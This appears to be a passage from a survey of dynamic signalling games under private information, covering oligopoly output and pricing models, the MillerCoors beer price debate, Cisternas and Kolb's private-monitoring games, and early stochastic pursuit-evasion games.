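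The model stays tractable mainly because all firms see the same price. If each firm watched its own noisy measure of the price, firm 1 would have to estimate firm 2's readings as well as firm 2's cost. This difficulty returns in the next section, where a leader cannot see what the follower has observed. It also matters that each firm's cost stays constant over time. A firm needs its past outputs to interpret past prices, and if its cost kept changing, its current cost would no longer summarise those outputs.

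With normal distributions and linear strategies, the public belief about everyone's costs can be described by a mean and a variance, and anyone can calculate the variance in advance. Without these assumptions, a firm's belief would still be the public belief conditioned on its own cost, so the regress would still stop, but the public belief could change shape with every price. As in Vasal and Anastasopoulos's game, linear strategies keep beliefs normal, and when beliefs are normal, a firm's best response to linear strategies is also linear. Normal distributions also require the model to allow negative costs and outputs, although suitable parameters make them very rare.

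Symmetry reduces the public belief to a single mean. If the firms differed, the public would need a separate estimate of each cost and a matrix of covariances. Bonatti and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to allowing such differences but call the resulting equations daunting. They assume independent costs for convenience, since symmetric correlation would change only the starting values.

### Producing more to look efficient

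If firm 1 produces slightly more than its rivals expect, the price falls. The rivals attribute part of the fall to low costs, so Π falls too. Since β is positive, they cut their output, and firm 1 later sells at a better price. Its best output is

Q = (output that maximises current profit) − (λ/2)·∂V/∂Π

where V is the value of its future profits and λ measures how strongly the public belief responds to the price. A higher Π encourages rivals to produce, so ∂V/∂Π is negative and the second term adds output.

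Part of this extra output is the same for every firm. As in the earlier games, this part misleads nobody, but a firm that left it out would appear to have high costs. The rest is larger for low-cost firms, which can produce the additional units more cheaply and gain more when their rivals cut output. Signalling therefore makes output more sensitive to costs and the price more informative.

Learning also makes a firm's output more sensitive to its cost. Suppose two firms ignore the future. While the rival knows nothing about a firm's cost, the firm produces half a unit less if its cost is one dollar higher. Once the rival knows this cost, it responds by producing a third of a unit more, and the high-cost firm produces two-thirds of a unit less in total. If the two firms' average cost is held fixed, a dollar more on the firm's own cost also means a dollar less on its rival's, which lowers the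 firm's output by another third of a unit. Learning alone would thus move α from −1/2 to −1.

Signalling, by contrast, adds most at the start, when beliefs are easy to move and firms have plenty of time to benefit, and nothing at the end. The table shows the combined effect for two firms that do not discount, calculated from Bonatti and colleagues' equations. Trading ends when prices have removed 90 per cent of the initial variance of total cost. The expected prices assume that p̄ is 100 and the mean cost is 30.

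| Variance left | Weight on own cost, α | α if both firms ignored the future | Weight on public belief, β | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.79 | −0.50 | 0.35 | 39 |
| 63% | −0.86 | −0.56 | 0.44 | 42 |
| 40% | −0.91 | −0.64 | 0.51 | 45 |
| 25% | −0.91 | −0.71 | 0.54 | 48 |
| 16% | −0.89 | −0.79 | 0.54 | 51 |
| 10% | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.51 | 53 |

Both weights grow while learning dominates and shrink as the signalling incentive fades. Bonatti and colleagues prove that each weight has a single peak when firms do not discount future profits, and their numerical results suggest the same is true when firms do. The expected price starts more than a quarter below its full-information level of 53 and rises toward it.

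The difference between two firms' outputs is α times the difference between their costs. Because α peaks in the middle of the game, so does the more efficient firm's lead. In a long game, that firm's market share can temporarily exceed its long-run level. Expected industry profits can then rise above their full-information level despite the overproduction, because the lower-cost firm produces more of the output. Consumers are better off on average throughout the game.

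### Solving from both ends

Separation fails here too, because the public variance follows

dγ/dt = −α²γ²/σ²

and so falls faster when output is more sensitive to costs. This equation runs forward from a known starting point, γ(0) = n·g₀. The incentives run backward from T, when no firm has a future to influence and α and β must equal the weights of firms that care only about current profit. Those final weights depend on γ(T), which depends on every earlier α.

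This is a boundary value problem, meaning that some of its conditions apply at the start and others at the end. Bonatti and colleagues solve it by guessing the final variance and working backward, the same method Choi and Larsen use for the traders' model.

No general theorem guarantees that such a problem has a solution, but Bonatti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if r is greater than κ(n)·g₀/σ², where κ(n) is at most n − 2 + 1/n, or if T is less than σ²/(3n·g₀). With two firms, a discount rate above g₀/(2σ²) is therefore enough. Equilibria also exist somewhat outside these limits, but if firms do not discount, no equilibrium of this kind exists once the horizon is long enough, probably because the signalling incentive becomes too strong. Numerical results suggest that the equilibrium is unique, but this is unproven.

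When an equilibrium exists, α is always −1/2 or lower, so the price always carries some information about costs. Over a long horizon, the public belief approaches the true average cost, and outputs approach those of firms that know all the costs. But a firm with several rivals learns only their average cost. The price depends on total output, and all firms use the same rule, so rivals with costs of 20 and 40 have the same effect on the price as two rivals with costs of 30. Because demand is linear, a firm needs only this average to choose its best output.

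Doraszelski and colleagues studied a newly deregulated British electricity market and found a similar pattern of low but rising prices that later settled. They attributed it to firms gradually learning to play an equilibrium by trial and error. Bonatti and colleagues show that forward-looking firms could produce the same pattern, but acknowledge that their model is unlikely to explain a later period of falling prices there.

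The incentive to overproduce also depends on firms' costs being unrelated. If one firm's low cost implies that its rivals' costs are low too, revealing that cost encourages them to expand. When all firms share the same unknown cost, they hold back at first and produce heavily near the end, much like the insider traders.

### Raising prices to look expensive

When firms choose prices instead of outputs, the incentive reverses. A firm wants its rivals to charge more, and they will if they expect it to charge more. It therefore wants to appear to have high costs.

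George Mailath showed in 1989 that this raises prices in a two-period duopoly. In *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2024) calculate how large the effect becomes when firms set prices many times. In their model, each firm's cost changes from period to period but tends to stay near its last value. All prices are public, and Sweeting, Tao and Yao look for equilibria in which each price reveals the firm's current cost exactly. Everyone then knows last period's costs and has the same forecast of the current ones, so beliefs about beliefs are simple.

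For a price to reveal a high cost, a firm with a lower cost must be unwilling to copy it. The lowest-cost firm charges the price that maximises its current profit. For higher costs, the price rises with cost at the rate

(future gain from appearing slightly costlier) / (current profit lost by charging slightly more)

A firm with high costs loses less from a price increase, because it earns less on each sale that it gives up.

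In one example, two firms' costs can vary only between $8.00 and $8.05. With full information and no signalling, each would charge $22.62. One period before the end, signalling raises the average price to $22.88. But when prices respond more to costs, a firm gains more from influencing its rival's beliefs, so the incentive to signal is stronger in each earlier period. In a long game, the average price settles near $24.70. Five cents of uncertainty about costs thus raises prices by about two dollars, although they remain far below the $45.20 that would maximise joint profits.

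The effect shrinks as the number of firms grows, so a merger can strengthen it. In the same example with three firms, a merger of two firms that brings no cost savings raises the merged firm's price by 38 per cent and the remaining rival's by 20 per cent. Without signalling, the increases would be 28 and 10 per cent.

### The MillerCoors joint venture

In June 2008 the US Department of Justice allowed Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest American brewers, to combine their US operations. It expected large savings, partly because Coors beer could be brewed at Miller breweries closer to its customers. But the prices of Miller and Coors beers rose, as did those of their larger rival, Anheuser-Busch.

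Sweeting and colleagues test whether signalling can explain this. They use weekly supermarket prices in 45 regional markets from January 2001 to October 2007, when the companies announced the venture. Bud Light, Miller Lite and Coors Light represent the three brewers. They assume that a 1 per cent price increase reduces a brand's sales by 3 per cent, and that 85 per cent of the lost sales go to the other two brands.

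They then choose five cost parameters so that the model's simulated prices match six statistics from the data: two average prices, a measure of how widely Bud Light's prices vary, and three measures of how prices depend on the previous week's prices. In the main version, each brewer's cost for a 12-pack can vary within a 62-cent range.

Sweeting and colleagues assume that the venture lowers the cost of Miller Lite and Coors Light by $1.17 per 12-pack, just enough to prevent a price increase under ordinary competition with full information. The signalling model nevertheless predicts that Bud Light will rise from $10.09 to $10.65, or 5.6 per cent, and the other two brands from $9.96 to $10.51, or 5.5 per cent. In their *Online Appendices* (2023), they estimate that the three brands actually rose by 4 to 6 per cent relative to imported beers.

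This is a close match, especially since they used no prices from after the announcement to fit the model. The match depends on the assumed savings. If these were 50 cents larger, the predicted increases would be 4.5 per cent for Bud Light and 2.5 per cent for the others. Other versions of the demand assumptions and price data give increases of 3.3 to 9.4 per cent.

Changes in how prices move from week to week provide a further test. Sweeting and colleagues compare their model with one in which brewers know each other's costs but, after the venture, put a weight of 0.15 on their rivals' profits. They chose that weight to produce a similar increase in average prices.

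| Before → after the venture | Data | Signalling | Weight on rivals' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of Bud Light prices | $0.141 → 0.165 | $0.189 → 0.356 | $0.198 → 0.227 |
| Spread of Miller Lite prices | $0.168 → 0.185 | $0.271 → 0.355 | $0.261 → 0.232 |
| Effect of Bud Light's last price on its own price | 0.430 → 0.500 | 0.389 → 0.424 | 0.396 → 0.397 |
| Effect of Miller Lite's last price on Bud Light | 0.081 → 0.100 | 0.080 → 0.153 | −0.001 → 0.000 |
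| Effect of Bud Light's last price on Miller Lite | 0.057 → 0.098 | 0.046 → 0.147 | 0.005 → 0.002 |

The signalling model correctly predicts the direction of every change, and it alone explains why a brand's price depends on its rivals' earlier prices. But it greatly overestimates the size of some changes. For example, it predicts that the spread of Bud Light's prices will almost double, but the spread grew by about a sixth.

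Sweeting and colleagues also find that domestic beer prices rose more in markets farther from the breweries, while imported beers show no such change. This fits signalling if brewers keep their trucking cost per mile secret, since uncertainty about the total cost then grows with distance. They call this assumption speculative.

### Signalling or collusion?

The best-known alternative explanation is that the venture made it easier for the two remaining large brewers to coordinate. In *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, Miller and Weinberg (2017) reject the hypothesis that brewers moved from one competitive equilibrium to another. They estimate that prices after the venture were 6 to 8 per cent higher than they would have been under competition. In an earlier draft, *The Market Power Effects of a Merger* (2016), they calculate that each of the two brewers behaved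 as if it received 26 per cent of the other's profits. Without coordination, Anheuser-Busch's costs would have had to rise by 13 per cent to explain the prices, and company documents show no sign of this.

However, this test assumes that the brewers know each other's costs, so it cannot distinguish collusion from signalling. Miller and Weinberg say in the draft that they cannot rule out signalling as an alternative, or the possibility that the recession helped the brewers to coordinate.

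*Efficiencies Brewed* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2013) finds that greater concentration raised beer prices by about 2 per cent, but that cost savings offset this on average. The paper compares regions where the venture had different effects, so its method does not explain an increase common to all regions. Miller and Weinberg's draft puts that common increase at about 4 per cent.

Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021), in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, propose that Anheuser-Busch announces a markup above competitive prices and the other domestic brewers adopt it because a deviation would bring back competitive pricing everywhere. They estimate this markup at $1.20 in 2007 and $1.80 in 2010, and attribute 50 cents of the increase to the MillerCoors joint venture. They cite Justice Department filings alleging that Anheuser-Busch deliberately made its price increases transparent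 and that MillerCoors largely followed them.

Sweeting and colleagues reply that a firm trying to signal would also want its prices to be transparent. They add that the published parts of Anheuser-Busch's pricing plan contain no threats to punish rivals, which collusion would require. Miller and colleagues do cite an industry history in which Anheuser-Busch used price cuts as punishment, but the history's only example of a price war is from 1953 to 1955.

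The signalling explanation is weakest in its assumptions about demand. If many customers switch to imported or craft beer when domestic prices rise, a brewer gains less from persuading a rival to charge more. When Sweeting and colleagues estimate demand with all beers in one group, as Miller and Weinberg do, only 38 to 48 per cent of a leading brand's lost sales go to the other two leading brands. Putting the three brands in their own group raises this to 72 to 90 per cent. Sweeting and colleagues use 85 per cent, which they defend by pointing out that imports gained no noticeable market share after domestic prices rose. In a simpler two-firm example, a figure of 60 per cent produces only modest price effects, and the equilibrium disappears if costs are too persistent.

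The collusion estimates are less sensitive to this question. In a *Supplement* to their article (2017), Miller and Weinberg remove all switching between domestic and imported beer. The estimated share of rivals' profits falls to 0.18 or 0.21, depending on the demand model, but remains well above zero.

Economists may never be able to tell signalling from collusion using beer prices, because both raise prices and a sufficiently elaborate collusive strategy could probably reproduce the weekly patterns too. Sweeting and colleagues suggest looking at industries where firms choose quantities. There, as in Bonatti and colleagues' model, signalling leads firms to produce more than they would with full information, while collusion leads them to produce less.

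## A leader who cannot see what the follower has observed

In Bonatti and colleagues' model, all firms learn from a single price, so none has to guess what another has observed. People in an organisation rarely have a shared record like this. Employees form private impressions of their leader's aims, and the leader observes their responses only imperfectly. *Signaling with Private Monitoring* (Cisternas and Kolb, 2021) studies games of this kind, in which a player sends signals without knowing what the other player has observed.

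### One private signal and one public signal

The sender knows its type, a number θ that never changes. The receiver knows only that chance drew θ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance γ₀. From time 0 to time T, the sender continuously chooses an action a and the receiver an action b. Neither sees the other's action directly. Over a short time dt, two signals change by

dY = a·dt + σ_Y·dZ_Y, which only the receiver sees

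dX = b·dt + σ_X·dZ_X, which both players see

where Z_Y and Z_X are independent random noise. Payoffs are quadratic. The sender cares about the whole game, while the receiver does whatever is best at the moment.

Let R be the receiver's estimate of θ. The sender wants to know R because it determines what the receiver will do. If the sender could see R, it would learn nothing more from its own past actions. A low R after a series of high actions would mean that the noise had hidden them. A sender who can't see R has to consider what the receiver has probably observed, and its past actions matter because high actions make high readings of Y more likely. The sender's second-order belief, S, is its expected value of R, which depends on the public signal X and on everything the sender has done.

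The sender's past actions depend on θ, so S is private too. The receiver has to estimate S from its private readings to predict the sender's next action. The sender then seems to need an estimate of that estimate, and so on.

### Where the chain stops

The solution is easiest to see if the public signal is pure noise. The receiver knows the sender's rule, so it can subtract the predictable part of each reading of Y and combine the rest into one noisy reading of θ. Its estimate R is a weighted average of that reading and the prior mean μ. If the receiver's variance has fallen from γ₀ to γ, the reading has weight 1 − γ/γ₀. The sender knows θ and expects the noise to average zero, so it expects the reading to equal θ. Therefore

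S = (1 − γ/γ₀)·θ + (γ/γ₀)·μ

Past actions have dropped out of the formula because a sender who follows the rule takes actions that θ determines.

When X is informative, imagine an outsider who knows the players' strategies but sees only X. The outsider's estimate of θ is the public belief Π, and its variance is γ_Π. The receiver sees X as well as Y, so by the law of iterated expectations the outsider expects R to equal Π. The sender knows one thing more than the outsider, which is θ. With normal distributions, learning θ shifts the expected value of R by θ − Π times the covariance of R and θ, divided by the variance of θ. The covariance is the amount of variance that the receiver's private readings have removed, γ_Π − γ. This gives Cisternas and Kolb's central formula:

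S = χ·θ + (1 − χ)·Π, with χ = 1 − γ/γ_Π

The weight χ is the share of the outsider's uncertainty that the receiver has resolved in private. It starts at 0, when everyone holds the prior belief, and stays below 1.

Suppose the outsider's estimate is 1 with variance 0.8, and the receiver's variance is 0.4, so χ is 1/2. A sender of type 2 expects the receiver's estimate to be 1.5, so S is 1.5. A receiver whose estimate is 1.2 substitutes it for θ and expects S to be 1.1. The sender expects the receiver's guess at S to be 1.25. The sender's next-level expectation is 1.125, and the sequence approaches the public belief of 1. Each player can calculate every level from the public belief and one private number.

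The players can therefore use rules of the form

a = β₀ + β₁·S + β₂·Π + β₃·θ

b = δ₀ + δ₁·R + δ₂·Π

where the weights vary over time in a way that both players know in advance.

### Why the sender still has to remember

The sender's rule includes S because S equals a combination of θ and Π only as long as the sender follows that rule, and testing for an equilibrium also requires checking that the sender wouldn't gain by departing from it.

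Take a sender of type 2 with a prior mean of 0, no public signal, and a receiver whose variance has halved. The formula gives S = 1. If the sender has been exaggerating, so that the receiver's combined reading is 3 on average, the correct value of S is 1.5. Neither θ nor the public belief has changed, so the sender has to keep track of S separately. In general, S moves according to

dS = (αγ/σ_Y²)·(a − ā)·dt + a response to surprises in X

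where ā is the action that the sender thinks the receiver expects, and α is the total weight of θ in the sender's behaviour. S rises when the sender does more than the receiver expects, and it rises faster when the receiver is still uncertain.

The departure does not restart the regress, because the receiver can't detect it and keeps using the formula, and the sender knows this. One extra number is therefore enough, as it was for the insider traders and the firms. The receiver's actions, which are based on its inflated estimate, affect X, so the public belief also responds after a while.

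Part of the one-controller theory still applies here. The variance of the sender's belief about R is χγ whatever the sender does, because changing its actions shifts only the mean. The sender can therefore estimate first and optimise afterwards if the receiver's rule is fixed. This separation fails for the game as a whole, as it did for the firms.

### A second way to reveal a type

Substituting the formula for S into the sender's rule gives the total weight on θ:

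α = β₃ + β₁·χ

The first term is the direct effect of the type on the action. The second arises because senders of different types have acted differently, and so expect the receiver to have formed different estimates. In the example with a public belief of 1 and χ = 1/2, a sender of type 2 expects the receiver's estimate to be 1.5, while a sender of type 0 who has seen the same public news expects 0.5. If a sender's action depends on what it thinks the receiver believes, this difference also affects the action. Cisternas and Kolb call this the history-inference effect. It disappears if the receiver's estimate is public, because all types then agree on R.

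Whether the effect helps or hinders the receiver depends on the sign of β₁, which differs between applications.

### A team that learns more and performs worse

In the first application, θ is the right course of action for an organisation, and only the leader knows it. The leader wants to keep their action a close to both θ and the follower's action b, and loses (a − θ)² + (a − b)² per unit of time. The follower wants only to match the leader's action.

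A leader facing a high θ has taken high actions and expects the follower to have noticed, so the leader expects a high b. Because the leader wants to match b, it has a reason to choose even higher actions. Here β₁ is positive, and the history-inference effect makes the leader's actions more informative.

The table compares a leader who sees the follower's estimate with one who gets no feedback. The figures follow from Cisternas and Kolb's equations for a game of length 4 without discounting, with γ₀ = σ_Y = 1.

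| | Leader sees the follower's estimate | Leader gets no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on θ at the start | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Weight on θ at the end | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Follower's variance at the end | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Expected loss from miscoordination | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| Expected loss from missing θ | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Total expected loss | 1.25 | 1.43 |

A leader with feedback starts by putting a large weight on θ to teach the follower. The weight then falls, because less time remains to benefit from what the follower learns and the follower's estimate becomes harder to move. Without feedback, the direct weight β₃ also falls, from 0.77 to 0.50, but the history-inference effect grows from 0 to 0.27, so the total weight stays at 0.77. This leader starts with a slightly lower weight than a leader with feedback because later actions will be informative anyway.

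The follower learns more without feedback, but the team does worse. The expected loss from miscoordination is σ_Y²·ln(γ₀/γ_T), where γ₀ and γ_T are the follower's initial and final variances, so it depends only on how much the follower has learned. This is because the follower learns only from actions it could not predict, and it fails to match those actions.

With a noisy public signal and some discounting, the weight on θ typically rises and then falls. The leader introduces change cautiously at first, goes further as the follower seems to understand, and accommodates the follower near the end, when both rely more on the public belief.

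The leader cannot simply tell the follower what θ is, because Cisternas and Kolb interpret θ as knowledge too rich for the available means of communication, such as practical know-how that people pick up by watching someone work. The result therefore applies best to organisations where explaining is hard, and has little relevance where a manager could put the knowledge in a memo.

In *Signaling with Private Monitoring*, an earlier version of their paper, Cisternas and Kolb (2020) also consider a follower who wants to match θ instead of the leader's action. This follower responds more strongly to its private estimate, so the leader has more reason to influence that estimate, and both signalling and learning increase.

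### A politician who is better off not knowing

In the second application, θ is a politician's private bias, and the prior mean of 0 represents neutrality. The politician loses (a − θ)² per unit of time by taking an action a that goes against their own views. At the end they also lose ψR², where R is a news outlet's estimate of their bias and ψ measures how much they care about that estimate. The outlet gets private tips about the politician's actions and always tries to report the bias accurately.

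Because strongly biased politicians have acted on their bias and expect the outlet to have noticed, they correct their behaviour more than moderates do. β₁ is now negative, so the history-inference effect makes different types look more alike.

Politicians can benefit from not knowing their own reputations. If a news outlet's estimate of a politician's bias is public, all types with the same reputation make the same correction for it. The outlet expects that correction and subtracts it, so the correction conceals nothing. If politicians have to infer their reputations from their past actions, the correction varies with their bias and hides part of it.

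Cisternas and Kolb prove that the sender does better with no feedback than with full feedback if there is no discounting and ψ is below σ_Y²/γ₀. With ψ = 0.9 and T, γ₀ and σ_Y all equal to 1, their equations imply an expected loss of 0.39 without feedback and 0.47 with it. The outlet's final variance is 0.60 without feedback and 0.56 with it. The condition on ψ matters because uncertainty about R makes it harder to choose the right correction. When the politician cares a lot about reputation, or the outlet is very uncertain at the start, this difficulty could outweigh the benefit of concealment. The theorem compares only the two extremes, so it does not show that every reduction in feedback helps.

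The public belief affects behaviour here even though it enters neither player's payoff. An unbiased politician who has departed from the usual rule may think that the outlet sees no bias, although the public record suggests a positive one. The outlet expects a downward correction from anyone with that record. Without one, it would infer a positive bias, so even this politician has to make the correction.

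### An insider whose orders leak

The third application adds a second trader to Kyle's market. An insider knows the asset's value θ, and the second trader sees a noisy leak of the insider's orders. As before, the price equals the public belief Π. Each of the two traders earns θ − Π per share and pays a trading cost equal to half the square of its order.

The second trader is myopic and orders R − Π shares. Given θ, this order averages S − Π, which equals χ·(θ − Π). For every dollar of mispricing, the second trader therefore adds an average of χ shares to the insider's α shares. The coefficient χ starts at zero and grows as the leak continues, and the market maker comes to regard the total order as more informative.

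An insider who has bought a lot expects the second trader to be optimistic and to push up the price. This gives the insider a reason to buy before the price rises, so β₁ is positive until the end. But the insider's orders also create later competition from the second trader, so the insider lowers β₃. In Cisternas and Kolb's numerical example, the insider trades less aggressively overall than it would without a leak.

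In the example, price impact starts below its level in a market without a leak, later rises above it, and falls again near the end as the market maker learns. Cisternas and Kolb prove that in any linear equilibrium of this game, price impact exceeds the no-leak level some of the time. Prices can therefore react strongly to orders while the insider is trading cautiously, so price impact alone is a poor measure of the amount of insider trading.

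This result requires the trading cost. In the 2020 version the insider paid no such cost, and Cisternas and Kolb proved that no linear equilibrium exists, however noisy the leak is. The second trader's repeated orders would pass the leaked information to the market maker and move prices against the insider. The insider would then want to trade before its earlier orders had this effect, and with unlimited chances to trade it would use all its information in the first instant. Holden and Subrahmanyam found a similar rush between rivals with identical information, but here there is only one insider, and its rival learns from the leak of the insider's own orders.

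### A central bank that guesses what the market expects

The journal version, *Signalling with Private Monitoring* (2025), replaces the team with a central bank. *The Central Banking Beauty Contest* (2024), a post by Cisternas and Kolb on the Liberty Street Economics blog, explains this application without the mathematics.

The bank has private information about how much inflation would be best for the economy, and it can raise output by creating more inflation than the market expects. The market anticipates this extra inflation, so the bank has to create it just to avoid a negative surprise. Prices then rise faster without any gain in output. Economists call the excess an inflationary bias.

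Market participants interpret the bank's policy through private signals. The bank sees survey data about their expectations, but when the data are poor, it must also use its own past policy to infer what they believe.

In the model, the bias grows over time. If the bank surprises the market today, the market's later expectations rise, which makes further surprises worse for the bank, but this deterrent weakens as the end of the game approaches. Noisy surveys make the bias larger. Beliefs about beliefs average past data twice, so the market's expectations respond less to a surprise and the bank has less reason to avoid one.

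Even less accurate surveys raise the bias early on but can lower it later, because the bank relies more on its past actions to estimate what the market believes. As in the team, this makes its current actions more informative, so the market responds to them more strongly and the deterrent recovers. Better surveys would probably reduce the bias overall, but not at every date.

### Solving forward and backward at once

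An equilibrium requires the players' learning and behaviour to fit together. Learning follows

dγ/dt = −α²γ²/σ_Y²

dχ/dt = α²γ·(1 − χ)/σ_Y² − δ₁²γχ²/σ_X²

The first equation has the same form as the firms'. In the second, stronger signalling raises χ, while the last term lowers it when the public signal is informative, because the sender then relies less on its own past. Both equations run forward from γ = γ₀ and χ = 0.

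As in the firms' game, the weights in the sender's rule are solved backward from their short-sighted values at time T, which here depend on the final value of χ. There are seven linked equations. Two have known starting values, and the other five, which describe β₁, β₂, β₃ and two coefficients of the sender's value function, have conditions at time T. The remaining coefficients follow from these.

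Solving the games with firms and insider traders took only one guess, for the final variance, because symmetry made everyone learn at the same rate. Here the sender and the receiver can reveal information at different rates, so γ alone need not determine χ. If the receiver cares about θ only because it affects the sender's action, as in the team game, χ is a known function of γ and one guess is again enough. In the politician's game the outlet cares about θ itself, so no such function is available and one guess is not enough.

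For the general case, Cisternas and Kolb guess the entire paths of γ and χ. They use these to solve the behaviour equations backward from T, then use the resulting weights to solve the learning equations forward from 0, which gives new paths for γ and χ. If the new paths match the guess, learning and behaviour are consistent and the paths describe an equilibrium.

Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair of paths reproduces itself, provided that the procedure is continuous and never leads outside a suitable set of paths. The difficulty is to keep the weights from growing without limit on the backward pass. Apart from a term that pulls them toward their short-sighted values, their rates of change are proportional to γ, which never exceeds γ₀. They therefore can't move far if the game is short enough, and existence holds whenever

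T < C/γ₀

The constant C depends on the payoffs and the noise but not on the discount rate. Doubling the initial uncertainty about the sender halves the guaranteed horizon. When there is a final payoff, as in the politician's game, the theorem also limits how sharply that payoff can curve.

The limit on the horizon reflects the proof more than the game, because Cisternas and Kolb derive it from rough bounds that use little of the equations' structure. With full feedback or none, the team has an equilibrium for any horizon, and Cisternas and Kolb note that some of the solutions they plot for intermediate cases may lie beyond the guaranteed range. However, nobody has shown that equilibria always exist beyond that range. Schauder's theorem also doesn't establish that the equilibrium is unique or that repeating the procedure from an arbitrary guess would converge to it.

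### How much depends on the assumptions

The results in the first two applications do not depend on the receiver being short-sighted. Cisternas and Kolb prove that if the receiver only wants to predict the sender's type or action, the same equilibrium survives when the receiver is patient. A patient receiver could influence the public belief by departing from its best prediction, but this would not make its own readings of Y any more informative, so it would predict less accurately now without improving its later predictions.

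That proof does not cover the trading game, where a patient second trader would consider how its trades affect later prices. Cisternas and Kolb reply that a patient receiver would require no further beliefs, only additional backward equations for its own weights. They add that economists are already familiar with the new incentive, which is to influence what others infer from a public signal. Their reply is persuasive about the method, but a patient second trader could still change the predictions for price impact.

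Cisternas and Kolb look for equilibria in linear rules, but the sender may deviate to any rule, linear or not, so the equilibria they find are genuine. Other equilibria may exist, and Witsenhausen's problem shows that a linear equilibrium can be far from the best one. Cisternas and Kolb defend the linear-quadratic model as a way to find forces that should also appear in more complicated settings. The history-inference effect seems likely to appear there, because the argument behind it, that people who acted differently expect others to see them differently, doesn't depend on linearity. The size of the effect, and comparisons such as the one between the two politicians, have less support outside the model.

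The assumption that the signal X is public is harder to relax. If the sender also saw the receiver's actions through private noise, the receiver would have to use its own past actions to guess what the sender had observed. Those actions reflected estimates it has since revised, so they would not reduce to its current estimate in the way that the sender's past actions reduce to θ. The sender would need a belief about an average of the receiver's past estimates, the receiver would have to estimate that belief, and each new belief would require another. A type that changed over time would also require more state variables.

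Cisternas and Kolb question whether people use strategies that complicated. The 2021 paper leaves open whether the two-sided case can be solved and how much the additional beliefs would affect behaviour.

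## Pursuit and evasion with separate noisy measurements

Cisternas and Kolb leave open the case in which neither player can see what the other has observed. Control engineers had met this case in the 1960s, when they asked how an interceptor should chase a target trying to escape. Rufus Isaacs had developed a theory of such contests in the 1950s for players who see everything, but the problem became difficult when each side had only noisy measurements of the other.

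### One move, different information

A one-move game from Willman (1968), in *Formal Solutions for a Class of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion Games*, is small enough to solve by hand. The state x is the distance by which the pursuer will miss if neither player does anything. It comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The pursuer chooses u and the evader v at the same time, and the final miss is

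y = x + u − v

The pursuer wants to minimise the expected value of ½·(y² + u² − 3v²), and the evader wants to maximise it. For the same effort, the evader therefore incurs three times the pursuer's penalty.

Suppose both players see x. The pursuer's best reply is to cancel half of the miss it would expect if it did not move, so u = −½(x − v). The evader's best reply is v = −½(x + u). Solving the two equations gives u = −0.6x and v = −0.2x, which leaves a miss of 0.6x.

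Ho, Bryson and Baron (1965), in *Differential games and optimal pursuit-evasion strategies*, solved the full-information game in continuous time. Each player's best move is again a multiple of the state. When the state is a single number, both multiples are proportional to a quantity S that follows

dS/dt = (T_p − T_e)·S²

where T_p and T_e measure how far each player's effort can move the final miss, relative to its cost. Working backward from the end, S stays finite if the pursuer always has the advantage. If the evader has the advantage for long enough, S becomes infinite and the game has no solution. Ho and colleagues also showed that proportional navigation, a guidance rule already in wide use, is an optimal way to intercept a target. Under this rule, the interceptor turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates.

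Behn and Ho (1968), in *On a class of linear stochastic differential games*, gave one player perfect information and the other noisy measurements. The player with noisy measurements can apply the full-information rule to its estimate. Its opponent adds a term proportional to the error in that estimate. The one-move game shows why. Let the pursuer see x plus noise of variance 1, so that its estimate x̂ is half its reading, and let the evader know both x and x̂. The solution is

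u = −0.6·x̂ and v = −0.2·x − 0.3·(x − x̂)

If the true state is 2 and the pursuer's estimate is 1, the pursuer moves by −0.6 instead of −1.2. The evader knows that the pursuer has underestimated the miss, so it chooses −0.7 instead of −0.4. The final miss is 2.1, compared with 1.2 if both players had seen the state. The pursuer cannot counter the extra term, because the error it expects in its own estimate is always zero.

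In a longer game, the evader has to know the pursuer's estimate to exploit the error. If no random shocks disturb the state, the evader may be able to infer the pursuer's moves from the state's path, and then infer the estimate from those moves.

Rhodes and Luenberger (1969) solved several other special cases, including one in which a player has no measurements. The solutions were close to those obtained by assuming separation. In a second paper that year, they gave both players noisy measurements but constrained the estimators they could use. Such a constraint can stop the regress, but only by ruling out longer estimators that a player might want.

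### Two noisy readings

In Willman's version, the pursuer observes z_p = x + w_p and the evader observes z_e = x + w_e. Suppose the noises w_p and w_e each have variance 1, and the players use the rules u = g·z_p and v = h·z_e.

The pursuer's estimate of x is z_p/2. It expects the evader's reading to have the same value, since the noise averages zero, and so it expects v to be h·z_p/2. Its best reply is half of −(1 − h)·z_p/2. The same reasoning for the evader gives a second equation:

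g = −(1 − h)/4 and h = −(1 + g)/4

The only solution is g = −5/17, or about −0.294, and h = −3/17, or about −0.176.

Under certainty equivalence, the players would apply the full-information gains of −0.6 and −0.2 to their estimates. Since each estimate is half the player's reading, the gains on the readings would be −0.3 and −0.1. The pursuer's actual gain is close to its certainty-equivalent value, but the evader's is 76 per cent larger.

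The difference comes from the players' beliefs about each other's estimates. The evader expects the pursuer's estimate to be half its own, so it expects the pursuer to cancel about 29 per cent of the miss, rather than the 60 per cent a fully informed pursuer would cancel. This leaves more of the miss for the evader to enlarge, so it pushes harder. The evader responds more strongly to its estimate, but the pursuer expects that estimate to be small, and these two effects on the pursuer almost offset each other.

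The table gives the expected cost under different assumptions about information, calculated from Willman's cost function.

| What the players know | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pursuer knows x and the evader's noisy reading | 0.275 |
| Both know x | 0.300 |
| Each knows only its own noisy reading | 0.441 |
| Neither has a reading | 0.500 |
| Evader knows x and the pursuer's noisy reading | 0.525 |

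In Witsenhausen's problem, a linear equilibrium can be much worse than another pair of rules. But Willman points out that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same cost. If two had different costs, the pursuer in the higher-cost equilibrium could switch to its rule from the lower-cost one. The evader cannot push the cost above the lower figure against that rule, so the pursuer would gain by switching, and the higher-cost pair would not be an equilibrium. The linear rules here are best replies to each other among all rules, so they form an equilibrium, and any nonlinear equilibrium must have the same cost.

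### Certainty coincidence

Although certainty equivalence fails, part of it survives. If the prior mean is m instead of 0, the equilibrium rules become

u = −0.6·m − (5/17)·(z_p − m)

v = −0.2·m − (3/17)·(z_e − m)

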